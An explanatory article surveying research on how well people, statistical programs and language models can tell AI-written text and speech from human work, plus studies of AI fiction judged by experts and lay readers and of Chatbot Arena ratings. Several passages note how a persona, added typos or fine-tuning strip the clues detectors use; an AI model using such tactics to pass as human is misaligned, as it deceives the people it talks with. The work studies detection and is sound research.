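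The choice of machine for the qualifying games matters because skill at catching a crude chatbot doesn't guarantee skill at catching a good one. In the 15-minute experiment, interrogators caught ELIZA in 83% of games but GPT-5 in only 41%. Qualifying interrogators against the machine under test would select the right people, provided the final test used new games. The machine's developer could still make the interrogators' experience less useful by changing its persona afterwards.

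Organisers should also keep candidates who are wrong nine times out of ten, since feedback might be all they need to become good judges.

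## Judges who detect what average judges miss

Better judges can help when the output contains evidence that average judges miss (a readout failure), but not when the evidence isn't there (an encoding failure). To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues gave the same texts to people, a simple statistical program and language models, and compared how well each identified the source.

### Pairs of answers to the same story

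The texts came from the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to study how well people understand what others are thinking. Each story involves something like a deception, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with an open question about a character. The researchers paired correct human answers with correct answers to the same story from GPT-4 (119 pairs) or GPT-5 (120 pairs), so nobody could spot the machine by a failure to understand the story. They did not tell the models to write like people.

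The human judges were 3,824 native English speakers recruited online. Each person read one story and one pair of answers, gave one verdict and explained it. Some had to say which answer was the human's, and others which was the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

| Judge | Question | d′ with GPT-4's answers | d′ with GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Which is the AI's? | 1.36 | 0.77 |
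| People | Which is the human's? | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The model that wrote the answers | Which is the AI's? | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The model that wrote the answers | Which is the human's? | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People were right roughly 77% of the time when they looked for GPT-4's answer and roughly 72% when they looked for the human's. With GPT-5's answers, those figures fell to about 65% and 55%. GPT-5 itself was right about 90% of the time, which is better than a d′ of 2 suggests. The researchers calculated d′ separately for each pair, from four verdicts in each order, and adjusted perfect scores to keep d′ finite. With so few verdicts, a judge who made no mistakes would have had a d′ of only 2.56.

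People did better when they looked for the AI's answer than when they looked for the human's, even though identifying one also identifies the other. Jones and Bergen asked interrogators in their three-party games to find the human, which may have made the task harder.

### Cues that people missed or misread

To measure how much information the answers held about their source, Zhao and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which predicts one of two outcomes from a weighted sum of measurements. The measurements were 12 features of the text, such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition. The regression identified the source of 98% of the answers in the GPT-4 pairs and 93% in the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, with fewer typos and more repetition. GPT-5's were about as long as people's, but had denser punctuation and fewer typos.

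People's errors with GPT-5 were therefore mostly readout failures, because the answers held plenty of information that people didn't use. Encoding may explain a small part of the decline, since the program also did slightly worse with GPT-5's answers.

The researchers then fitted the same kind of model to the judges' choices, to see which features had swayed them. Each feature i now has two weights. The first, eᵢ, measures how strongly the feature really indicates a human author, and the second, rᵢ, measures how strongly the judges treated it as a sign of one. The researchers compared the two sets of weights with

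alignment = Σ eᵢrᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² · √Σrᵢ²).

Alignment is 1 if the judges used every feature in the right direction and proportion, and −1 if they got the proportions right but every direction wrong. A second measure, overlap, uses the same formula but ignores signs, so it shows only whether judges relied on the right features in the right proportion. Suppose that only length and typos matter, with true weights of −2 and 1. A judge with weights of 2 and 1 has an overlap of 1. But she thinks longer answers are more likely to be human when they are less likely to be, so her alignment is (−4 + 1)/5 = −0.6.

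GPT-4 made this mistake. When it had to find the AI's answer, it tended to pick the longer one, which was usually correct. It also tended to pick the longer one when it had to find the human's answer. Its overlap on this second task was 0.84 and its alignment was −0.76, which explains the negative d′.

With GPT-5's answers, people had an alignment of 0.62 when looking for the AI's answer and 0.35 when looking for the human's. GPT-5 scored 0.92 on both tasks. People still gave considerable weight to length, which had been an excellent clue to GPT-4 but no longer helped. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned their rules from older chatbots and had not updated them. Participants who used chatbots at least a few times a week provide some evidence for this. When looking for the AI's answer, they relied on punctuation and typos instead of length, and they did better than other people.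 Their sensitivity was no higher than other people's when they looked for the human's answer.

### How far the experiment goes

The program's success proves that the information was there, but not that a person could have found it. The program learned from labelled pairs, whereas people saw one pair and got no feedback. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a much larger study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, gives some idea of how much this difference matters. It ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, who decided whether responses came from people or machines. The study scored detection by averaging the percentage of human responses that judges called human and the percentage of machine responses that they called machine, so guessing gives 50%. The tasks included picture captions, on which the human judges scored 57%, word associations (53%) and conversations (57%).

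Simple trained programs scored about 78% on captions and 66% on conversations, even though they saw only one sentence of each conversation at a time. But when Zhang and colleagues cut the programs' training to the small number of examples on which people had received feedback, people did better than the programs on captions. The programs still did better on word associations, and the two were about equal on conversations. Some of the programs' advantage as judges therefore comes from having seen many more labelled examples.

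Each person in Zhao and colleagues' experiment gave only one verdict, so the results cannot show whether a minority of them were skilled judges. GPT-5 judged only answers written by GPT-5, so its success could come from general reading skill or from familiarity with its own style.

The answers were also fixed, so judges could not ask GPT-5 follow-up questions, and GPT-5 was not trying to pass as human. A developer could tell it to make a few typos and use fewer commas, which might remove the most informative clues the program found. The result shows that GPT-5's ordinary writing was distinguishable from people's, but the test didn't measure how well GPT-5 could disguise its writing or how much a good interrogator could learn by questioning it.

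### Accurate judges with inaccurate explanations

If GPT-5 is a good judge of text, people might be able to learn what to look for from its explanations. Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing judges' written explanations with the features that predicted their choices. They call a judge's knowledge of its own method "meta-readout". A judge can have good readout but poor meta-readout, just as someone can recognise a face but describe it badly.

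GPT-5's explanations often mentioned features that it had used, but sometimes got their direction wrong. They listed an analytical tone, easy readability and a lot of detail as signs of AI, when GPT-5 had used all three as signs of a human in its choices. The alignment between its explanations and its choices was only 0.30, compared with about 0.63 for people in the experiment with GPT-4's answers.

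Zhao and colleagues do not think GPT-5 simply made up its reasons after the fact, because its explanations matched its choices better than chance. But anyone who followed its advice about tone or detail would have taken signs of a human for signs of a machine, and vice versa, so a convincing explanation of how to spot a machine is poor evidence that the judge can do it.

### People who have the skill

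Some people are very good at detecting AI text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. When five people who often used language models for writing tasks voted on each article, the majority was wrong about only one. The five had no special training, and the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised some of the AI articles. They relied heavily on words that chatbots overuse, but also noticed formality and a lack of originality.

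A panel's majority vote can be more accurate than its individual judges. If each of five judges is right 93% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 99.7% of the time. But even individually, judges who are right 93% of the time are far better than the average judges in the other studies.

This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen, who found no consistent link between chatbot use and success in their three-party games. The results may differ because of what people use chatbots for. Editing a chatbot's drafts requires attention to its prose in a way that asking it for recipes doesn't. Articles also give a reader far more text than a few short chat messages, and GPT-4.5 was using a persona designed to avoid the style that regular users would recognise.

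Professional knowledge of AI may help too. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised more of the machines' responses than other judges did. The experts did not differ significantly from other judges in how well they recognised human responses. If the two groups were equally good at this, the experts had higher sensitivity. But with only 33 experts, a modest drop in their recognition of human responses could have gone undetected. In that case, part of their advantage may have been a greater readiness to answer "machine".

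### A hint for people judging simulated patients

Average judges can improve if somebody tells them what to look for. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, using GPT-4o to play patients for medical training. They took transcripts of medical students interviewing doctors who acted as patients, gave GPT-4o the same case details and put the students' questions to it. Fifty psychology undergraduates then judged 20 excerpts each, half of them from GPT-4o.

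Twenty-five of the undergraduates first read a hint from the researchers that the computer tends to be more formal, avoids fillers such as "um", repeats words less and sometimes gives longer answers. Overall accuracy was 55% without the hint and 68% with it. Undergraduates who read the hint identified 52% of GPT-4o's excerpts, while those who didn't identified only 32%.

The hint could have worked just by making people more suspicious, but then they would also have mistaken more human patients for computers. Instead, their accuracy on human patients rose slightly, from 78% to 85%. The calculation for single items gives

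without the hint: d′ = z(0.32) − z(0.22) ≈ 0.3

with the hint: d′ = z(0.52) − z(0.15) ≈ 1.1.

A few sentences of advice therefore turned people who could barely tell the two apart into moderately good judges. The excerpts were the same in both conditions, so much of the original problem must have been that judges missed evidence the excerpts already contained.

The advice could quickly go out of date. A developer could undo much of it by telling GPT-4o to say "um" and repeat itself. The length clue already fails for GPT-5 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where people did badly partly because they still relied on it. Someone would need to keep checking the advice against new models.

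The undergraduates were not medical experts, but an expert would have had few mistakes to notice. Two expert reviewers found 96.6% of the replies accurate and appropriate across 1,094 exchanges with the simulated patients. GPT-4o was recognisable much more by its manner than by medical errors. A medical school could use this finding to decide whether the simulation is good enough for teaching, even if some students can tell the patients are simulated.

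Feedback without an explanation seems less effective. Zhang and colleagues told judges whether each of their practice verdicts was right, and the judges improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Perhaps judges need more than a short practice session to work out the useful clues that a hint gives them at once.

### Reading a transcript and asking the questions

In Zhao and colleagues' terms, a judge who asks the questions can improve both the encoding and the readout, but one who reads a finished transcript can improve only the readout, because someone else chose the questions.

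*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared interrogators with people who only read the transcripts, using 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party Turing test. The original interrogators were right in 64.8% of these games, but 109 students who each read 50 of the transcripts were right only 48.6% of the time. The students still caught ELIZA 85% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they judged the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time and actual humans only 58% of the time, which gives a d′ of about −0.6.

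Some of the gap may have come from differences between the two groups of people rather than from the task, since the researchers recruited the interrogators through social media and the readers from a university. The readers also couldn't see how quickly each partner replied. They improved as they went along, even without feedback. Many said they first looked for formal language and correct grammar, then became suspicious of excessive slang and informality.

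Rathi and colleagues found that readers did worse with longer transcripts, although these contained more evidence. This is probably because interrogators could end a game early and tended to do so when they were sure. Short transcripts were therefore more likely to contain a revealing answer than long ones, which often came from games in which the interrogator had found nothing.

Zhang and colleagues found an even larger gap. Their judges scored 57% when they read finished conversations. The researchers then built a mobile app in which a judge questioned a human and GPT-3.5 at the same time, and judges identified the machine every time, even when the human players tried to answer like a machine.

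The test conditions explain much of the perfect score. GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it was an AI and could not answer a question about politics or violence. Its answers also differed from people's in length and timing, despite the researchers' attempts to hide this. When they replaced it with Llama 3 70B and switched off its safeguards, judges no longer caught it every time in conversations of up to eight exchanges, though they did better as the conversations got longer. The readers and the live judges also saw different conversations on different topics, so questioning alone does not explain the difference between 57% and 100%.

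Neither study used the same machine throughout and randomly assigned judges of the same kind to either question it or read the transcript. But both suggest that a company could show its chatbot's transcripts to hundreds of people and find that they can't identify it, even though one person questioning it directly might.

### Machines as judges of conversation

Language models used to be poor judges of transcripts. GPT-4 was right about only 36% of Rathi and colleagues' transcripts, well below chance, and it usually mistook the best version of GPT-4 for a human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do much better. It used 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party games, and a program had to decide which conversation in each pair was with the human. The table compares two language models with the human interrogators. The last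 two columns separate games against machines with no persona, including ELIZA and GPT-4o, from games in which GPT-4.5 or LLaMa had a persona.

| Judge | All games | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The models were right more often than the interrogators, even though the models could only read the conversations and the interrogators had chosen the questions. Many of the interrogators' mistakes were therefore readout failures, in which the evidence was in the conversation but they missed it. GPT-4 judged only 48% of the same pairs correctly, so the improvement since 2024 is not due to easier material. Some of the improvement may be due to familiarity, because the newer models came out after GPT-4.5 and LLaMa and could have been trained on their output.

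Both models did much worse against the persona, even though the researchers had written it to fool people. Some of the gap is because the group without a persona includes ELIZA, which is easy to catch, but the persona also seems to have removed clues that people and language models both use. GPTZero, a commercial detector based on statistical patterns in text, was hardly affected. It classified 89% of all the pairs correctly when given only the hidden partners' messages.

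But GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught it every time. ELIZA's handwritten rules don't produce the statistical patterns of a language model. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general. This weakness wouldn't matter to a teacher checking essays, but it would matter in a Turing test, where the machine could work in any way. Testers could use both kinds of judge, since each catches machines that the other misses.

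### Judges who can hear the voice

People who could listen to conversations were better judges than most machines. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine speech systems and collected 2,968 verdicts from 397 listeners. Listeners took the systems for humans only 7% to 31% of the time. Other listeners' ratings suggest this was because the systems' rhythm was too regular, their emotions were unconvincing, and they agreed and apologised too much. The systems were close to people in logic and memory. Several of the clues that gave them away would be missing from a written transcript.

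Listeners judged 73% of the conversations correctly. Those who knew most about AI were right 79% of the time, and those who knew least 64%. Li and colleagues also tried nine general AI models as judges. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time, and the average was 45%.

These accuracy figures make some of the AI judges look less sensitive than they were. Two-thirds of the test recordings contained a machine's voice, so a judge who leaned towards "human" was bound to score badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o leaned that way heavily and was right only 41% of the time. It called 96% of the human conversations human, but also 73% of the conversations with speech systems. That gives

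d′ = z(0.96) − z(0.73) ≈ 1.2,

compared with about 1.5 for the human listeners and 0.8 for Gemini. So GPT-4o separated people from the speech systems better than Gemini did, despite its lower accuracy. It failed completely with a third group of recordings, in which a program read out a script in realistic voices. It called almost all of those human.

Li and colleagues then trained an audio model as a judge. They taught it first to rate recordings on 18 qualities, such as rhythm and emotion, as human listeners had done, and then to decide from those ratings. It was right 96% of the time, compared with only 57% when they trained the same model without the rating step. The recordings evidently contained enough information for almost perfect detection, and the model could use it after learning to rate the 18 qualities. The training examples included conversations with speech systems but no scripted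 recordings, yet the model still identified 93% of the scripted recordings.

### Judges who know the person

Judges can also have an advantage if they know the person a machine imitates. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) describe the Individual Turing Test, in which language models imitated a volunteer who had supplied ten years of private messages. Judges ranked possible replies by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. The imitations failed to convince judges who knew the volunteer but did much better with strangers.

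This comparison isolates the judge's knowledge more clearly than most, because all the judges assess imitations of the same volunteer but only some know that person. Any judge can check whether a reply sounds like something a person might write, but only an acquaintance can check whether it sounds like the volunteer. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, training a model on the messages worked better for everyday style, while letting it look up old messages worked better for opinions and preferences.

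Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two partners, one she knows and one imitating that person. They first ran 30 rounds with groups of three friends. Interrogators identified the right friend in 17 rounds (57%), which is consistent with guessing.

Gemini 1.5 Pro then imitated the paper's lead author, with access to 434,085 messages from his chats, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that an AI was involved. In ten rounds, Gemini competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and interrogators picked Gemini as the author in seven. In 20 other rounds, it competed with the author himself, and interrogators correctly picked him in 13.

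Neither result differs significantly from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues stress. Interrogators needed at least 15 correct choices in 20 rounds for a significant result. If their true accuracy were 65%, a study of this size would fail to reach significance about three times in four. The 95% confidence interval for the 13 correct choices runs from 43% to 82%, so the friends may have been unable to recognise the author or quite good at it.

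The friends' comments are more informative than the totals. The friends noticed that the program overdid the author's habits, for example by using too many emojis and starting several messages with "Yo bruh". It also let an insult pass when the author would have answered back. In one round the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the interrogator had been to a bachelor party, and the interrogator recognised him from this. The program saw the same exchange but did not follow up on it.

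The rules prevented friends from using much of what they knew about the author. The researchers set a topic for each round, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and banned unrelated personal questions. A friend could not ask what she had given him for his last birthday, because that would have made the game trivial. The author also had to play two games at once, which may have made him seem less like himself. A program that passes a ten-minute conversation on a set topic could still fail outside the study, where a suspicious friend would be free to ask about a shared holiday. Only six of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI.

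## Fiction and poetry judged by lay readers and by professional writers

A reader who can't tell which of two poems a machine wrote may still think one is better. Expert and lay readers have disagreed about the quality of the same AI passages. The experts changed their verdict when researchers trained the AI on the books of the author it had to imitate.

### Readers who preferred ChatGPT's poems

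In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh tested whether people could distinguish ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets such as Emily Dickinson and T.S. Eliot. According to Scimex's *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, 1,634 participants read ten poems each. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, notes that they did slightly worse than chance. With over 16,000 verdicts, the standard error under guessing is about 0.4 percentage points, so even a small shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. Like the interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for the human, these readers responded to a real difference but tended to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

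Another 696 people rated poems for 14 qualities, including beauty, emotion, rhythm and originality. Nature Asia reports that those who knew nothing about the authorship gave ChatGPT's poems higher ratings. Readers called them more inspiring, meaningful, moving and profound, according to University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*

Porter and Machery think the plainness of ChatGPT's poems explains both results. The poems were easier to understand, so people liked them. People expected to like human poems more, so they took their enjoyment as a sign of a human author. They also mistook the complexity of the real poets' work for incoherence produced by a machine.

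Davis, a computer scientist, thinks the AI poems are simply bad. A poetry professor at the University of Virginia suggests that the readers' preference may be a matter of taste. If so, the ratings are good evidence that ordinary readers enjoy ChatGPT's poems on a first reading. But because these readers preferred the poems that needed the least study, the ratings are weak evidence that ChatGPT can write poems that reward closer study.

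### Fourteen tests for a short story

Professional writers judged AI fiction from the same period much more harshly. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) adapted the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. These tests set people tasks such as finding unusual uses for an object, and measure fluency (the number of meaningful ideas), flexibility (their variety), originality and elaboration (their level of detail).

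The new version assesses a finished story instead of the thinking behind it. Eight creative writing experts proposed criteria, which the researchers turned into 14 yes-or-no tests under the same four headings. A story's score is the number of tests it passes, and a good story doesn't have to pass them all.

Ten other experts then applied the 14 tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words, 12 by professional authors and 36 by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts graded each story. On average, the professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests, ChatGPT's passed 9%, and those by Claude, the most successful model, passed 30%.

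The researchers also asked language models to apply the tests, but the models' verdicts barely correlated with the experts'. These results describe systems from 2023, both as writers and as graders.

One group of experts wrote the criteria and another applied them, so the choice of experts matters at both steps. Relying on experts follows a principle in creativity research that the best measure of a work's creativity is the collective judgement of experts in its field. Readers who mainly want a story to be easy to follow might have proposed different criteria.

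The poems and stories also differed in genre, length and the questions people answered, so only a study in which experts and lay readers judge the same texts can show how much the judges mattered.

### The same passages before both groups

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, they received 20 extracts, a description of the style and a detailed summary of an original passage, and wrote their own version from the summary. They had no time limit and earned $75 per passage.

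Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and paired each human passage with an AI passage on the same content.

For a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a narrower set of texts. They did this separately for 30 living authors:

1. They bought the author's books and divided them into extracts of 250 to 650 words.
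2. GPT-4o summarised what happened in each extract.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to turn those summaries back into the author's prose.
4. They gave this copy the summary of a passage they had left out of its training, and it wrote its own version.

Each of the 30 new passages competed with the three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs.

The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work. The lay judges were 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States. In one task, judges chose the better-written of two passages. In the other, they saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation that better captured its style. The researchers did not tell them who had written each passage. Three experts and about 20 lay readers judged every pair in each task, for a total of 10,920 verdicts.

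The published results are odds ratios. If p is the share of verdicts in favour of the AI, the odds of choosing the AI passage are p/(1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human one are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds ratio = (p/(1 − p))².

Squaring the odds makes preferences look more extreme than they are. For instance, an odds ratio of 8.16 means that judges chose the AI 74% of the time. The table gives the approximate percentages, with the odds ratios in brackets.

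| AI system | Question | Experts who chose the AI | Lay readers who chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Which is better written? | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompted | Which is closer in style? | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Fine-tuned | Which is better written? | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Fine-tuned | Which is closer in style? | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

With prompting alone, experts clearly preferred the human passages, while lay readers slightly preferred the AI's writing and had no significant preference on style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing and style. Dhillon said in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) that he was most surprised by how much depended on the way the researchers had used the models.

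The experts changed their minds much more decisively on style than on quality. The 95% confidence interval for their 58% on quality runs from about 52% to 63%, so they may have preferred the AI's writing only very slightly. Fine-tuned models also won most quality verdicts for 28 of the 30 authors, but this count pools both groups of judges, and lay readers gave seven in eight of those verdicts.

Judges compared the AI's writing with passages by skilled imitators of famous authors. The researchers left out the famous authors' own passages because judges might have recognised them or found them online. The results therefore can't show that a fine-tuned model writes as well as Han Kang.

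### Checks on the result

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the same 28 experts' judgements alongside those of 131 lay readers. By majority verdict, experts preferred the human's writing in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the AI's in 62.2% of the fine-tuned pairs. Because the analysis reuses the same expert judgements, it can't confirm that other experts would agree.

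That analysis found no significant difference between experts and lay readers after fine-tuning, but the larger sample of 516 lay readers did show a significant difference on both questions. After fine-tuning, the two groups now both favoured the AI, though lay readers still did so by a wider margin.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite two pieces of journalism as independent support. In a 2026 New York Times quiz, more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. This is close to the 57% of lay verdicts on quality that favoured prompted models, though people who choose to take a quiz may not be typical readers. A 2025 New Yorker essay described accomplished novelists who struggled to distinguish fine-tuned imitations from human writing. The essay is relevant to the claim about experts, but repeating the experiment with a new panel would be a stronger test.

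### Better writing or fewer giveaways

Fine-tuning may have improved GPT-4o's writing. It may also have removed the features that experts use to recognise chatbot writing, so they stopped marking it down.

Results from AI detectors suggest that fine-tuning removed such habits. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were much less likely to choose passages with high Pangram scores. The odds that an expert would choose a passage with the highest score were lower than for one with the lowest score by a factor of 6.3 for style and about 7.5 for quality.

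However, this doesn't show that experts penalised the passages for sounding like AI. Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so its score almost perfectly matched whether a human or an AI wrote the passage. The factors of 6.3 and 7.5 are close to the reciprocals of the figures for experts' preference for human passages (0.16 and 0.13). Experts could have disliked the AI passages for any reason and produced the same correlation. Pangram flagged only one in 30 of the passages from fine-tuned AI, so its scores there could show little about what experts liked.

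To look for more specific causes, the researchers asked Claude to list the clichés in each passage and kept those that two members of the team both recognised. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and experts' choices before fine-tuning, and for a statistically insignificant 1.3% afterwards. Most of the experts' dislike therefore had other causes. Clichés are also a fault in any prose, so an expert who marks a passage down for them may be recognising a chatbot or just bad writing.

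The lay readers' verdicts are better evidence that the writing improved. These readers had not penalised passages that a detector scored as AI-like, so removing the signs of AI should have made little difference to them. But their preference for the AI rose from 57% to 70% on quality and from 51% to 80% on style. The switch to GPT-4o alone doesn't explain this, because even the most popular prompted model won only 62% of lay verdicts on quality.

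The results on style also support a real gain in ability, because removing a chatbot's habits could make its prose less generic but would not supply those of a particular author. The copy of GPT-4o trained on Tony Tulathimutte's books used profanity and internet slang, as he does, and the one trained on Junot Díaz's used Spanish slang with some humour. Experts who could see the original passage preferred the fine-tuned imitations to those written by trained writers about three times in four.

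Haruki Murakami's model was fine-tuned on 22 books and Tulathimutte's on two, yet across the 30 authors the amount of text had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the AI. This would make sense if fine-tuning mainly suppressed the chatbot's usual manner, which might take little text. But two books may also be enough to learn a style.

Fine-tuning probably made GPT-4o better at imitating particular authors. It is less clear how much it improved the writing in experts' eyes. Researchers could test this by training a model on books by other authors and asking experts to judge its imitations. If the quality of its prose improved as much, the benefit would come from losing the chatbot's manner, not from studying the author. Researchers could also ask experts which passage they thought was the AI's, since experts in the study judged only quality and style.

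In either case, the winning system was trained on the same task it was tested on, turning summaries into one author's prose. Its training text was on average 583 times as long as the instructions the human writers received. After the fine-tuned model wrote its passages, GPT-4o corrected their grammar, awkward phrases and inconsistencies, and the researchers replaced passages that left out content or copied the original. The experts were judging the result of this whole procedure, including the corrections.

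### How far experts agree

The experts in the imitation study agreed with one another much more than the lay readers did. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where P is how often two judges agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance.

| AI system | Question | Experts' κ | Lay readers' κ |
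|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 0.54 | 0.26 |

If both answers are equally common, a κ of 0.67 means that two experts agree about 83% of the time, and a κ of 0.08 means that two lay readers agree only 54% of the time. The lay readers' average preference is still real, because thousands of verdicts can reveal a slight shared leaning.

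Experts agreed with each other most about the quality of the fine-tuned pairs, where their overall preference was weakest. They saw clear differences between the passages and often agreed on which was better, sometimes choosing the AI's and sometimes the human's. Guessing would have produced a κ close to zero. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning makes AI writing "indistinguishable even to trained writers", but this goes beyond the data, because nobody asked the experts to identify the AI passage, and they preferred its style far more often than chance would predict.

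Lay readers and experts also gave different reasons for their judgements. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts wrote more and were more likely to discuss the narrator's point of view or quote a particular image, and two experts often picked out the same flaw. A developer who tunes a model towards public votes would therefore have an incentive to make its prose easier to read, even where the style calls for difficult prose.

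In *Art or Artifice?*, experts agreed on individual tests with a κ of 0.41. Their total scores for a story correlated at 0.69, because disagreements on single tests partly cancel out in a total. Asking several narrow questions may be a more reliable way to judge a whole story than asking one.

The experts' agreement doesn't prove they were right about what makes writing good, because they may share a taste they learned on similar courses. One of the writers compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of American MFA programmes. The experts earned at least $7.50 per comparison, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour, so some of the difference in agreement may reflect how carefully each group read.

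### Knowing that a machine wrote it

In their second experiment, Porter and Machery also tested the effect of labels by telling one group of readers that the poems were by people, another that they were by AI, and a third nothing about who wrote them. According to Nature Asia, readers who believed that a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 qualities than readers who believed it was by a person, regardless of who had written it.

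This effect could weaken a blind test of quality, because a judge who recognises chatbot prose may mark it down for its origin as well as its faults. The frequent chatbot users who identified AI articles almost perfectly would be especially prone to this bias. Lay readers who miss the signs avoid it, so their verdict may sometimes be fairer. But the experiment with labels used non-experts and poetry, so it doesn't show how strongly a professional writer would react to recognising AI fiction.

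A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their expert judges and told them that AI had written some of the passages they preferred. Several were upset or doubted their own judgement. One said she had been looking mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier passage over the more original one. She may have noticed a real weakness in her first verdict, or learning that AI wrote the passage may have changed her view of it. Giving different experts the same passages with true and false authorship labels would separate these explanations.

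A publisher who wants to predict whether AI novels would sell also needs to know whether readers still prefer AI writing when it is labelled as AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their blind comparisons can't show this, and point out that a lower price might attract buyers even if the label puts them off.

### From a passage to a novel

A passage of 450 words can show whether a writer controls sentences, imagery and tone. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a longer work must sustain these qualities, and that people also write novels piece by piece. They chose short passages partly because they thought the models of the time could not balance plot, theme and coherence over thousands of words.

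Sustaining a quality throughout a novel is harder than showing it in one passage. A novel of 100,000 words contains about 222 passages of 450 words. If each had an independent 1% chance of a serious lapse, such as a character who knows something she hasn't yet learned, only about 11% of novels would have none. A judge who read one passage from each novel would almost never notice a lapse. An editor could correct the lapses, but then the result would depend on the editor as well as the model.

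The imitation task also gave both the AI and the human writers a summary of each passage's characters and events, so it did not test whether either could invent a plot or build towards an ending. The 1,400-word stories in *Art or Artifice?* were a broader test because experts could judge each story as a whole. Applying its 14 tests to stories by fine-tuned models would show whether their success with short passages extends to complete stories.

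## Chatbots ranked by public vote

Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and now Arena, ranks language models by public vote. Its voters choose the better of two texts, as the lay readers of AI fiction did, but they also write the questions. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to please these voters. A model can climb the ranking by becoming more capable or just more likeable.

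### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. She can continue the conversation, then votes that one answer is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site names the models only after she votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024. By 2026 there were more than 5.5 million votes on text, according to a talk by Gostev, a member of Arena's staff (*What Do Models Still Suck At?*, 2026).

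A simple share of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength ξ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The leaderboard converts them to ratings R on a scale like the one used in chess, where

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

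If chatbot A leads chatbot B by 100 points, voters who choose between them should prefer A 64% of the time. A lead of 400 points raises that to 91%.

Each rating is an average over whatever visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. Thirty prompts per topic is too few for precise figures, but the rating clearly depends on the mix of questions.

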